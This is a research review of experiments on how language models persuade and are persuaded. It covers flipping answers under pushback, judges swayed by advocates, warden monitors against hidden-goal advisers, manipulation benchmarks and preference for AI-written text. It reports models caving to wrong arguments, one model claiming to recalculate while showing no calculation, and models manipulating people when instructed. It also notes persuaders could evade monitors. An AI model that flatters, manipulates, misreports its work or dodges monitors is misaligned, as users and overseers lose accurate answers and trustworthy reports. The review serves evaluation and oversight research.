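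Reasoning probably helps most when a model can use it to check the answer independently. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models under group pressure. On MMLU, having the models reason first raised their resistance to wrong answers by 2.6 points and their receptivity to right ones by 2.2 points, although neither gain was statistically significant alone. The benefit came from 20 subjects in mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out the answer. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning did no better than other methods at combining resistance with receptivity.

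A target can also use its reasoning to justify giving in. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Grok 4.1 correctly named the skin as the largest organ in the human body. When the user suggested the liver, Grok switched and explained that the liver was the largest internal organ. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case with a question about which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics. The persuader argued for humans because a virus has to adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. The target accepted this new version of the question in its reasoning and reached the same wrong answer.

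Reasoning does not correct every weakness in how models assess evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models and found that sources with specious numbers influenced them about as much as plausible sources did, whether reasoning was on or off. By contrast, sources with specious methods had very little influence in either mode. A judge that reasons before its verdict may therefore still miss errors it does not check for.

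Zhao and colleagues also tested chains, in which one model persuades a second, which then tries to persuade a third. On factual questions, a weak intermediary could make persuasion much less effective. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time through Llama-3-8B. On matters of opinion, intermediaries could make persuasion more effective. In one chain that ended with DeepSeek-R1, the persuasion rate rose from 10.9% with no intermediary to 31.7% with two, then fell to 21.2% with three. A test of two models therefore may not predict how far a falsehood will spread through a larger group.

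### Questions with no agreed answer

A flip rate requires an answer key, which moral and legal disputes lack. The 2024 experiments in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* instead measured how far a conversation changed the target's choices. Each scenario offered two actions. The researchers asked the target about it repeatedly, in six different wordings, and recorded how often it chose a given action. After a conversation with a persuader, they asked again. Their main measure is the average size of the change:

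change in action likelihood = (1/N) Σ | p_after(a | x) − p_before(a | x) |

Here p is the share of responses that favour action a in scenario x, and N is the number of comparisons. If a target chooses to keep a promise in 90% of its responses before the conversation and 40% afterwards, the change is 0.5.

With Llama-3.1-70B as the persuader and Claude 3 Haiku as the target, the average change was 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 in clear ones. A likely reason is that the target had no strong preference in many of the ambiguous cases, so a modest argument could change its choice. But the measure counts changes in either direction, so random variation and arguments that backfire also raise it. It also doesn't show whether the new choice was better or worse.

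Suttle and Lillis's main experiment tested how much a ruling depends on the advocate and how much on the case. They chose fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty model configurations then acted as judges, reading the facts and one argument for each side. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

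The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate systematically got the easier side. If rulings depended only on the cases, each advocate would win about half of its contests against any other. The judge's persuadability is its distance from that even split:

persuadability = | m₁ − m₂ | / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, the judge's persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

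Averaged across all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the more successful advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. Chance slightly inflates the lowest averages, because with about 100 contests per pair, even a judge that ignored the advocates would score around 0.04 rather than zero.

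A low score can mean that a judge forms its own view of the case, but a judge that decides at random would also score low. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning and GPT-5.1 both averaged around 0.1, but other tests suggest that they did so for different reasons. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of trials and GPT-5.1, at medium effort, in 17%. Some of these changes were random, since GPT-5-nano gave its usual verdict only 72% of the time when it repeatedly decided the same case without arguments. When the judges read only an argument against their original decision, in a fresh prompt, GPT-5-nano sided with that argument 82% of the time and GPT-5.1 17%. GPT-5-nano apparently resisted the better advocate only because it could not tell which argument was better.

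Courts are supposed to respond to good arguments, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault either. To look for signs that the judges were responding to legal content, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. In all eight match-ups between two copies of the same advocate, the copy with the summary won more often, but usually by a small margin. Two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments both rated GPT-5.1's highest, as the model judges did. The model judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated its arguments lowest. The graduates disagreed with each other on 80 of 180 comparisons, so their ratings are only a rough standard.

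Most judges were more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones, although models probably know more American law. On factual questions, one would expect knowledge to make a model harder to persuade. Suttle and Lillis suggest that when two advocates compete, a judge may need legal knowledge to recognise the stronger argument. However, there were only five cases from each jurisdiction, so the difference may come from the particular cases.

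### Warnings from a third model

A target may resist persuasion better if another model watches the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden" that reads the exchange and sends the target private notes when it suspects manipulation. The warden can't see the persuader's private reasoning or block its messages, and the target makes the final decision.

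In the first experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fund to invest in or which files a coding assistant could access. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal that went against the participant's interests. Participants made the decision that served this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. The reduction ranged from 45 percentage points in the investment task to 19 in a hiring task, where the effect was not statistically significant.

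The warnings also made people slightly less willing to follow good advice. Honest advisers' success fell by 8.6 points, partly because the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their study of people whether participants responded to the warden's advice, to the alerts or merely to its presence.

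The researchers simulated fourteen decisions, using the strongest model from each of seven families as the persuader and the weakest as the target. Wardens reduced the persuaders' success from 34.7% to 12.3%. But they also reduced the success of honest advisers by 14.8 points, so much of the protection came from making the targets more cautious in general. The targets followed the warden's advice very closely, so a mistaken warden could mislead them.

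A warden was effective even when it was no stronger than the model it protected. Persuaders succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was the same model as the target, compared with 10.8% when it was as strong as the persuader. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, since a weak model may notice pressure or an unsupported claim even if it could not make the decision well itself. However, the persuaders' general instructions did not mention a warden, so the results may not hold against a persuader that knows about the warden and tries to evade it.

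In a smaller set of simulations, persuaders' success was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could send only a fixed alert. Telling the target to watch for manipulation also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told the target to identify misleading statements and explain why they should not affect its answer. Targets given this instruction were harder to persuade, but they could also write out their reasoning, while the ordinary prompt allowed only a single letter. The benefit may therefore come partly from the reasoning. The researchers also caution that the instruction can stop a target from accepting useful corrections.

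## Do these experiments measure persuasion or something else?

A target that changes its answer after reading an argument may have been persuaded by the argument. It may also have given way because someone disagreed, played a part that the prompt suggested, had no firm answer to begin with, or produced a different answer the second time by chance. Experimenters can test each explanation with a control.

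| Possible reason for the change | Control | Result that would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation, or the effect of a second question | Ask again neutrally, without an argument | Answers change about as often as they do with the argument |
| Deference to disagreement | Object without giving reasons, or give an irrelevant argument of the same length | This works about as well as the real argument |
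| Uncertainty | Sample the first answer many times | Most changes occur on questions where the first answers already varied |
| Agreement with whatever comes last | Argue for the right answer when the target is wrong | The target accepts right and wrong answers equally often |
| Role-play | Keep the argument but remove the role | The target keeps its answer |

These controls are uncommon. Huang and Zhang compared fourteen earlier designs for measuring how models respond to pushback. None had a control that removed only the pushback from the conversation, although seven had a partial version.

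### Changes that need no argument

Huang and Zhang replay a short conversation that consists of a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. In the control, they delete the user's line and keep everything else identical. The effect of a line is the difference between the two, averaged over N questions:

effect = (1/N) Σ ( r_line − r_control )

Here r is the share of replays in which the model abandons its earlier answer. The researchers ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models, using moral vignettes and arithmetic problems. The users in these replays state opinions or object without giving arguments, but the same subtraction would work if they gave them.

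The control without objections matters more for some models than for others. On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers when nobody objected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%. If Haiku 4.5 changed 30% of its answers after an argument, the argument would account for only four percentage points above that 26% baseline. Models also tend to return to their usual answer. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model had given only occasionally, most models dropped it readily, largely regardless of what the user said.

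A single run can miss this kind of variation, so Gupta, Jindal and colleagues drew twenty answers per question in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). If a model gives way in 20% of draws, its most likely response is still to hold firm, and an experiment that records only that response will show a rate of 0%. A model that gives way in 60% of draws can look as if it always does. The flip rates in *Who Flips?* could be too high or too low for this reason, because they come from models at temperature zero, a setting that selects the most likely response.

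### Does the content of the message matter?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) asked four small open models questions, showed them messages from six simulated peers and asked again. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure, and 34.9% when three peers chose the right answer and three chose a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B changed 44.0% of its answers when the peers were unsure, slightly more than when they were split. Its very high flip rates in other experiments may therefore be partly due to unstable answers.

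A placebo is a stricter test because it looks like a reason but contains none. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports that two model judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' padding experiment, meaningless text worked nearly as well as reasoning on one small target. But content matters in some settings. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that one-sided arguments on divisive questions moved models towards the side the arguments favoured, and that the arguments' content consistently explained the shift.

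Even messages without reasons differ in their effects. Gupta and colleagues compared objections that named an alternative answer with objections that did not. Naming one raised the share of responses that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Some of this increase is expected, because a model that abandons its answer can match an unnamed alternative only by chance. The researchers also moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question, with slight rewording. On the same 36 questions, this made one small model abandon its answer 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. A difference in how often two models abandon their answers may therefore come partly from the prompt template.

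Huang and Zhang found that the kind of pushback could change which models looked most sycophantic. Some of their users stated the opposite opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong"), and others only disputed the answer ("I don't think your answer is right"). They compared the resulting rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, near 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On the moral vignettes, the average correlation was 0.82 between different wordings of an opinion and 0.88 between different wordings of a dispute, but −0.01 between an opinion and a dispute. For example, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38.1 points after an opinion and 4.7 after a dispute, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by 2.9 points after an opinion and 15.2 after a dispute. The separation between the two kinds of pushback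 shrank when the models had to answer yes or no, partly because pushback made them more likely to say "no" whichever way the researchers phrased the question.

### Uncertainty and correction

A model that is unsure of its answer has good reason to listen to others. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty by asking each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

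H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that chose answer a. H is 0 if every sample chose the same answer and 1 if the samples split evenly between two answers. The researchers then suggested a wrong option and asked the model whether to switch. On economics questions, seven models switched 10.1% of the time on average when H was 0 and 37.6% when H was above 0. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%.

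Uncertainty does not explain most of the switching, however. Leaving out the uncertain questions lowered the average switching rate in economics only from 12.6% to 10.1%, because the models were consistent on most questions. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern on moral vignettes. The effect of pushback was about 40 points larger when a model's own verdicts were divided, but vignettes on which all 21 of its verdicts agreed still contributed about half of the total effect in the most affected models.

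Guo and colleagues call the switching that remains at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". Their control doesn't justify that label, because repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, not how much reason it has to be confident in them. A model can give the same answer a hundred times and still reasonably treat a user's suggestion as evidence.

Arguing for the right answer as well as the wrong one tests whether a model can tell them apart. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers chose the same wrong answer, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six chose the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their errors, up from 32.7%. Wrong peers therefore had a much larger effect than right ones. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the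 peers gave no reasons that might have helped. The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored them.

Even when a model switches to the correct answer, the other party may not have persuaded it, because an objection can simply prompt the model to check its work. Huang and Zhang observed this on arithmetic problems that require tracking two counters through many rounds. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of its second replies. Most of the opinions and objections raised that share to between 70% and 91%, and the replies with calculations usually reached the correct answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51.1 points.

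Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. In one case it had to say whether a counter would end above or below 93.5. The true value was 87. Haiku 4.5 first calculated 93 and correctly answered "smaller". When the user expressed confidence in the opposite answer, it said it was recalculating carefully but showed no calculation, gave the value as 94 and answered "larger". A count of all changed answers does not show this difference between the two models.

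### Models playing a part

Some experiments ask the target model to play a person. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) prompts the target to simulate someone who holds a given belief with a strength between 0 and 100. If the target's stated belief then changes, it may only be predicting how such a person would respond, and it may not predict this well. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that models prompted to play human targets did not reproduce how real people's beliefs changed.

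A prompt can also suggest a role indirectly. In an experiment from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model tended to agree with two opposing positions when the prompt presented the user as a casual friend. Its agreement fell to 5% with a neutral framing and 2% with an expert one. Presenting both positions exposes this compliance because no consistent view supports both.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested some target models with a system prompt that assigned them low self-esteem. On factual yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini's resistance score fell from 84.0% to 64.5%, but several other models' scores changed little. After each persuasive message, the researchers asked the target the original question separately and read its answer from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", to avoid relying on its replies in the conversation.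 *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a similar probe, which detected shifts that the persuaded agents rarely mentioned in their posts.

Such probes can distinguish a polite reply from a changed answer, but they don't rule out role-play, because the target has still read the conversation and may still be playing a role in it. Researchers could ask a person again a week later, but a model in a fresh session normally has no memory of the argument, so it would return to its original answer even if the argument had convinced it. A better test is to remove the role and keep the argument. The distinction matters less for oversight, because a wrong grade does the same damage whether the judge was persuaded or was playing an agreeable colleague.

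### Nine tests of persuasiveness

The experiments above concern the target. Measurements of the persuader have a similar problem, because different tests of persuasiveness may not measure the same ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine such tests on fifteen models, ranging from the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the target and GPT-4o as the judge wherever a test needed one. Three of the tests originally had each model persuade a copy of itself, which mixes its persuasiveness with its resistance to persuasion.

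The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking follows general capability, which the researchers measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction-following.

| What the model has to do | Type | Score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase support for a claim about a social issue | Rational persuasion | Change in the target's rating | 0.90 |
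| Justify a choice between two arguments | Rational persuasion | Judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational persuasion | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Rational persuasion | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant target into a harmless request | Rational persuasion | Judge's rating | 0.50 |
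| Get the target to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Con the target into donating money | Manipulation | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| Convince the target of a false claim | Manipulation | Share of false answers | −0.57 |
| Defend a wrong answer in a group of three | Manipulation | Shift in the others' answers | Not calculated |

The group test gave unstable results, so the researchers left it out of most analyses. Correcting for measurement noise raised the average rank correlation between the other eight tests only from 0.25 to 0.29. Across all nine tests, seven models came first, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The results were consistent mainly in showing that the smallest models were weak persuaders. Among the five frontier models, which matter most for safety decisions, the average correlation between tests was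 0.00.

Dementaviciute and colleagues identify two likely sources of the disagreement. One is refusals, which they scored as zero because a refused attempt persuades nobody. A model could therefore rank low for declining a task. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused to play the secret-word game at all.

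This calculation misses indirect refusals, such as correcting a false claim instead of defending it. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, that test's average correlation with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

The other source is the type of task. As the table shows, most rankings on rational persuasion followed capability, while most on manipulation did not. The rational persuasion tests also agreed fairly well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.03 for the manipulation tests. With so few tests, this division may be due to chance. It also overlaps with the effect of refusals.

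A persuasion score depends on both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to try. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. Its low manipulation scores show that it usually declined to manipulate, but they don't show how well it would do so if it agreed.

Willingness to manipulate also varies by task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how often six models manipulated others in six environments, and the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055 between environments. Instructions and binding incentives had the most influence on manipulation when models had an incentive to misrepresent their future actions, while task difficulty mattered most when the incentive was to misrepresent a fact. The second situation is closer to that of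 a model whose answers a judge will grade.

### Persuaders who follow orders

Nearly all of these experiments instruct the persuader to persuade. One prompt in *It's the Thought that Counts* includes the line "you should persuade as if your life depends on it". Critics can fairly object that such a test measures how well a model follows instructions and provides little evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

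Evidence from ordinary conversations supports part of this objection. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated users who asked five models for advice or information. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, but their list of techniques includes logical appeals and encouragement, so almost any helpful advice would qualify. When they told the models to be persuasive, selective framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, and invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies.

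*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro with more than 10,000 people. When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one. When it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, 8.8% did. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views on policy, so counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

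The usual reply to the objection is that a worst-case assessment must measure what a model can do, because a user could give it the same instructions or it could acquire a goal that makes persuasion useful. Tests that instruct a model to persuade can measure this, but only if the model tries. Scoring refusals as zero could therefore make a capable persuader look safe. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with the secret-word and donation games, but outside researchers usually have access only to the released model.

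To estimate how often a judge will make mistakes in normal use, researchers also need to test it on arguments from models that weren't told to persuade. Kim and Khashabi's experiment comes closer to this because it used other models' ordinary reasoning, which was enough to change many answers.

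## Do models give more weight to AI-written than to human-written arguments?

Models wrote almost all the arguments in the experiments described so far. If models are especially receptive to text by other models, those experiments overstate how easily a person could mislead a model. A model judge might also side with an AI agent against a person who had the better case.

Discussions of this worry often conflate three claims: that models prefer AI-written text to human-written text, that a model favours its own output over that of other models (self-preference), and that a model changes its verdict more readily when another model wrote the argument. The third bears most directly on persuasion. None of these claims implies the others. A model could prefer AI prose in general without favouring its own, and it could rate an AI-written argument as the better of two without changing its answer.

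When a judge compares answers from two models, a general preference for AI text favours neither, but self-preference can tip the result if one answer comes from the judge's own model. A general preference matters when people and models compete for the judge's approval, for example when a human programmer disputes an AI agent's account of a bug.

### Two descriptions of the same thing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models generally prefer AI-written text. They collected descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B) then wrote their own versions. The same models, acting as selectors, read the human text and an AI text about the same item and recommended one product, one paper for a literature review or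 one film to buy. The prompt did not reveal who had written either text.

The writing models worked from different material for each kind of item. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features without the promotional prose, and the models wrote from the title and that list, so the human and AI descriptions should contain much the same facts. For papers, the models read the full text without its abstract. The researchers asked them to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise they wrote two to three times as much. For films, the models received only the title and year and had to recall the plot, so their summaries may not contain the same facts as the human ones.

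A preference for AI text could simply mean that the text was better. To check this, the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing who had written the texts. The table shows the percentage of choices in which people and models picked the item with the AI-written text.

| Item | AI text written by | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
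| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as how much more often models choose AI-written text than people do. Models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, but people also leaned towards them, so the bias is 17 points rather than the full 28 above an even split. The bias is 53 points for GPT-4's product descriptions and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

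The selectors saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Llama-3.1-70B chose the first product 73% of the time. Swapping the order keeps this tendency from favouring either author, but it also pulls the measured preference towards 50%. In the researchers' example, a model picks the first text regardless of author in 80% of cases and the AI text in 90% of the rest, so its measured preference for AI text is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%. Some models may therefore have stronger preferences than the table shows.

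### Prejudice, style or quality?

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models' preference for AI-written texts was discrimination. The models did not know who had written the texts, so they may have responded to regularities of style rather than to AI authorship. Human texts, especially those by amateurs, might also be less polished. And if developers train models to write effectively, the models' preferences could reflect efficient communication rather than prejudice.

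*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) argues that the human texts were not a weak comparison, because sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and scientists put a lot of effort into abstracts. The researchers had also asked people to choose between the texts, to find out whether the AI texts were more effective, and people favoured the AI texts less than the models did. The researchers accepted that style might be the trigger and described a possible "halo effect", in which a model rates a product more highly because it prefers the prose. They still consider this a mistake, because the style of an advertisement is not evidence that the product is good.

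Their answer is most convincing for products, where people and models differed widely. It is weaker for abstracts and films, where the gap is smaller and the human choices came from six people. Those people could also say they had no preference, whereas the prompts told the models to pick one.

Another difficulty is that both texts describe the same item, so a selector loses nothing by choosing the better-written one. The preference does harm only when it outweighs a real difference between items, for example when a selector recommends a worse kettle because a model wrote its description. The experiment does not show how large a difference in quality the style could outweigh, and a model judge's errors would depend on that.

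### Does a model favour its own text?

Because the same five models wrote and selected the texts, the experiment also contains evidence about self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the researchers' public records, which hold 21,828 valid choices, and looked for a premium that selectors give to their own model's text. GPT-4 choosing GPT-4's descriptions 90% of the time would not demonstrate one, since every other selector might like those descriptions just as much. The analysis therefore splits each result into parts:

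y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of choices in which selector j preferred model i's text to the human text, and μ is the overall average. a_i measures how attractive model i's writing is to all selectors, b_j measures how much selector j favours AI text in general, and e_ij is noise. The bracket equals 1 when the writer and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for a model's own text. When every writer is paired with every selector, γ equals the average preference for a model's own text minus the average for other models' text.

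| Item | Own model's text chosen (%) | Other models' text chosen (%) | Premium (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8 | 77.5 | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4 | 62.0 | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| Combined | – | – | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from a permutation test, which recomputes the premium after changing which selector counts as each writer's "own". If it makes no difference whether a selector wrote the text, these reassignments should often produce a premium as large as the real one. The five selectors can be matched with the five writers in 120 ways, and 17 of these gave a combined premium at least as large as the real one, so p = 17/120, or 0.14.

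The models could still give their own text a small premium. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a combined premium of five percentage points, but it can't rule out one below about four. The film results were the noisiest, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to make a valid choice. By comparison, all five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin concludes that these models share a preference for AI-written text and show no detectable preference for their own. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on that business. But the analysis uses public data, so others can repeat it.

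The order of the options could have hidden a model's preference for its own text, so Żatuchin checked for that too. Order determined 72% of Llama-3.1-70B's choices about its own product descriptions, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. This made the model appear to disfavor its own writing. Among the choices that stayed the same in both orders, its preference for its own text was only 1.9 points higher than for other models' text.

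Experiments on hiring report a much stronger effect. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a market in which applicants use models to polish their résumés and employers use models to screen them. Their original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred their own résumés to those written by people or other models, even with quality controlled. Against human-written résumés, the self-preference bias ranged from 68% to 88%. That range alone does not establish self-preference, because a model that favored all AI-written text equally would also prefer its own résumés to people's. Only the comparison with other models' résumés can distinguish self-preference from a general preference for AI-written text.

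Self-preference in grading also appears to be smaller and less consistent than early work suggested. According to Żatuchin's review, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own summaries, but later experiments found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks was mostly justified, because their own answers were right.

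Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for the judge to predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own output is usually easy for it to predict, so a judge could favour that output without recognising it as its own. If models trained on similar data can also predict each other's output easily, they would favour AI-written text in general and their own only slightly more.

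Developers also need to consider whether judges give higher scores to models from their own family, such as a larger or smaller version of the same model. Żatuchin's review lists several experiments in which judges raised the scores of related models by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. The *AI–AI bias* data cannot confirm this, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company.

### When the text changes the answer

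An older experiment comes closer to persuasion than the choice between product descriptions, which doesn't involve giving up a correct answer. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models factual questions, each with two short passages. A search tool had found one passage on Wikipedia, and a model had written the other in response to the question. The researchers kept only the questions for which one passage led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. They matched the passages' average lengths to within 3% and randomized their order.

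On one dataset, GPT-4 answered 91% of the questions correctly when the AI-written passage was the correct one, but only 18% when the Wikipedia passage was correct. It had answered all of the questions in that second group correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. The four models lost about four fifths of their correct answers when a wrong AI-written passage was added to a correct Wikipedia passage, compared with between 8% and 29% when a wrong Wikipedia passage was added to a correct AI-written one.

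Those figures suggest that AI-written text changes answers far more easily than human-written text, but the passages differed in more than authorship. Because the model wrote to answer the question and the Wikipedia author wrote about a topic, the AI-written passages shared about twice as much vocabulary with the question. The models favoured them most where that difference was largest. A Wikipedia passage that leads to a wrong answer may also be about a slightly different subject, which makes it easier to dismiss than a passage that states a wrong answer outright.

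Search tools also cut articles into pieces of about a hundred words, often in the middle of a thought. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had the models write longer passages and cut them to the same length. They measured the preference as:

preference = (g − r) / (g + r)

Here g is the share of answers that match the AI-written passage, and r is the share that match the retrieved Wikipedia passage. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the AI-written passage, and −1 that it always follows Wikipedia. Wikipedia was right on every question in the test, so the ideal score was −1. In one dataset, cutting the AI-written passages short lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama-2-13B. In other words, Llama-2-13B went from following the AI-written passage about four times as often as Wikipedia to about one and a half times as often. In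 a second dataset, the score for GPT-3.5 fell less, from 0.64 to 0.57.

Much of the apparent preference for AI-written passages was therefore a preference for complete passages. The rest may come from how directly the passages addressed the question, since none of the human-written ones were composed to answer it.

These models did seem to favour their own passages. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to the four models and found an advantage of 0.148 on the preference scale for a model's own passages, although passages by a closely related model did almost as well. Żatuchin adds that a model's own passage tends to repeat what the model already believes, so the advantage may come from agreement rather than authorship. Tan, Sun and colleagues had partly addressed this by selecting questions where the passages contradicted the answer the model gave from memory. On one dataset, their figures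 for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B imply an advantage of about 0.12 on those questions, compared with 0.13 on the full set. Agreement with memory therefore does not seem to explain the advantage, but two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

In *Who Flips?*, by contrast, target models gave in to arguments they had written themselves about as often as to arguments written by other models.

### Which human arguments persuade models?

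Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared how people and models respond to the same human-written arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the person who wrote the post and judged whether each reply changed their view.

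Their measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, which is 0.5 because half of the replies had succeeded. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when it is perfect. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models matched the person's verdict on 54% to 59% of the replies. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a post does not contain everything that might sway its author, and another person might not predict the outcome much better. But the models agreed with one another much more than with people, which is consistent with a shared taste.

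The models made different kinds of errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to convince a person, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three fifths of those that had succeeded.

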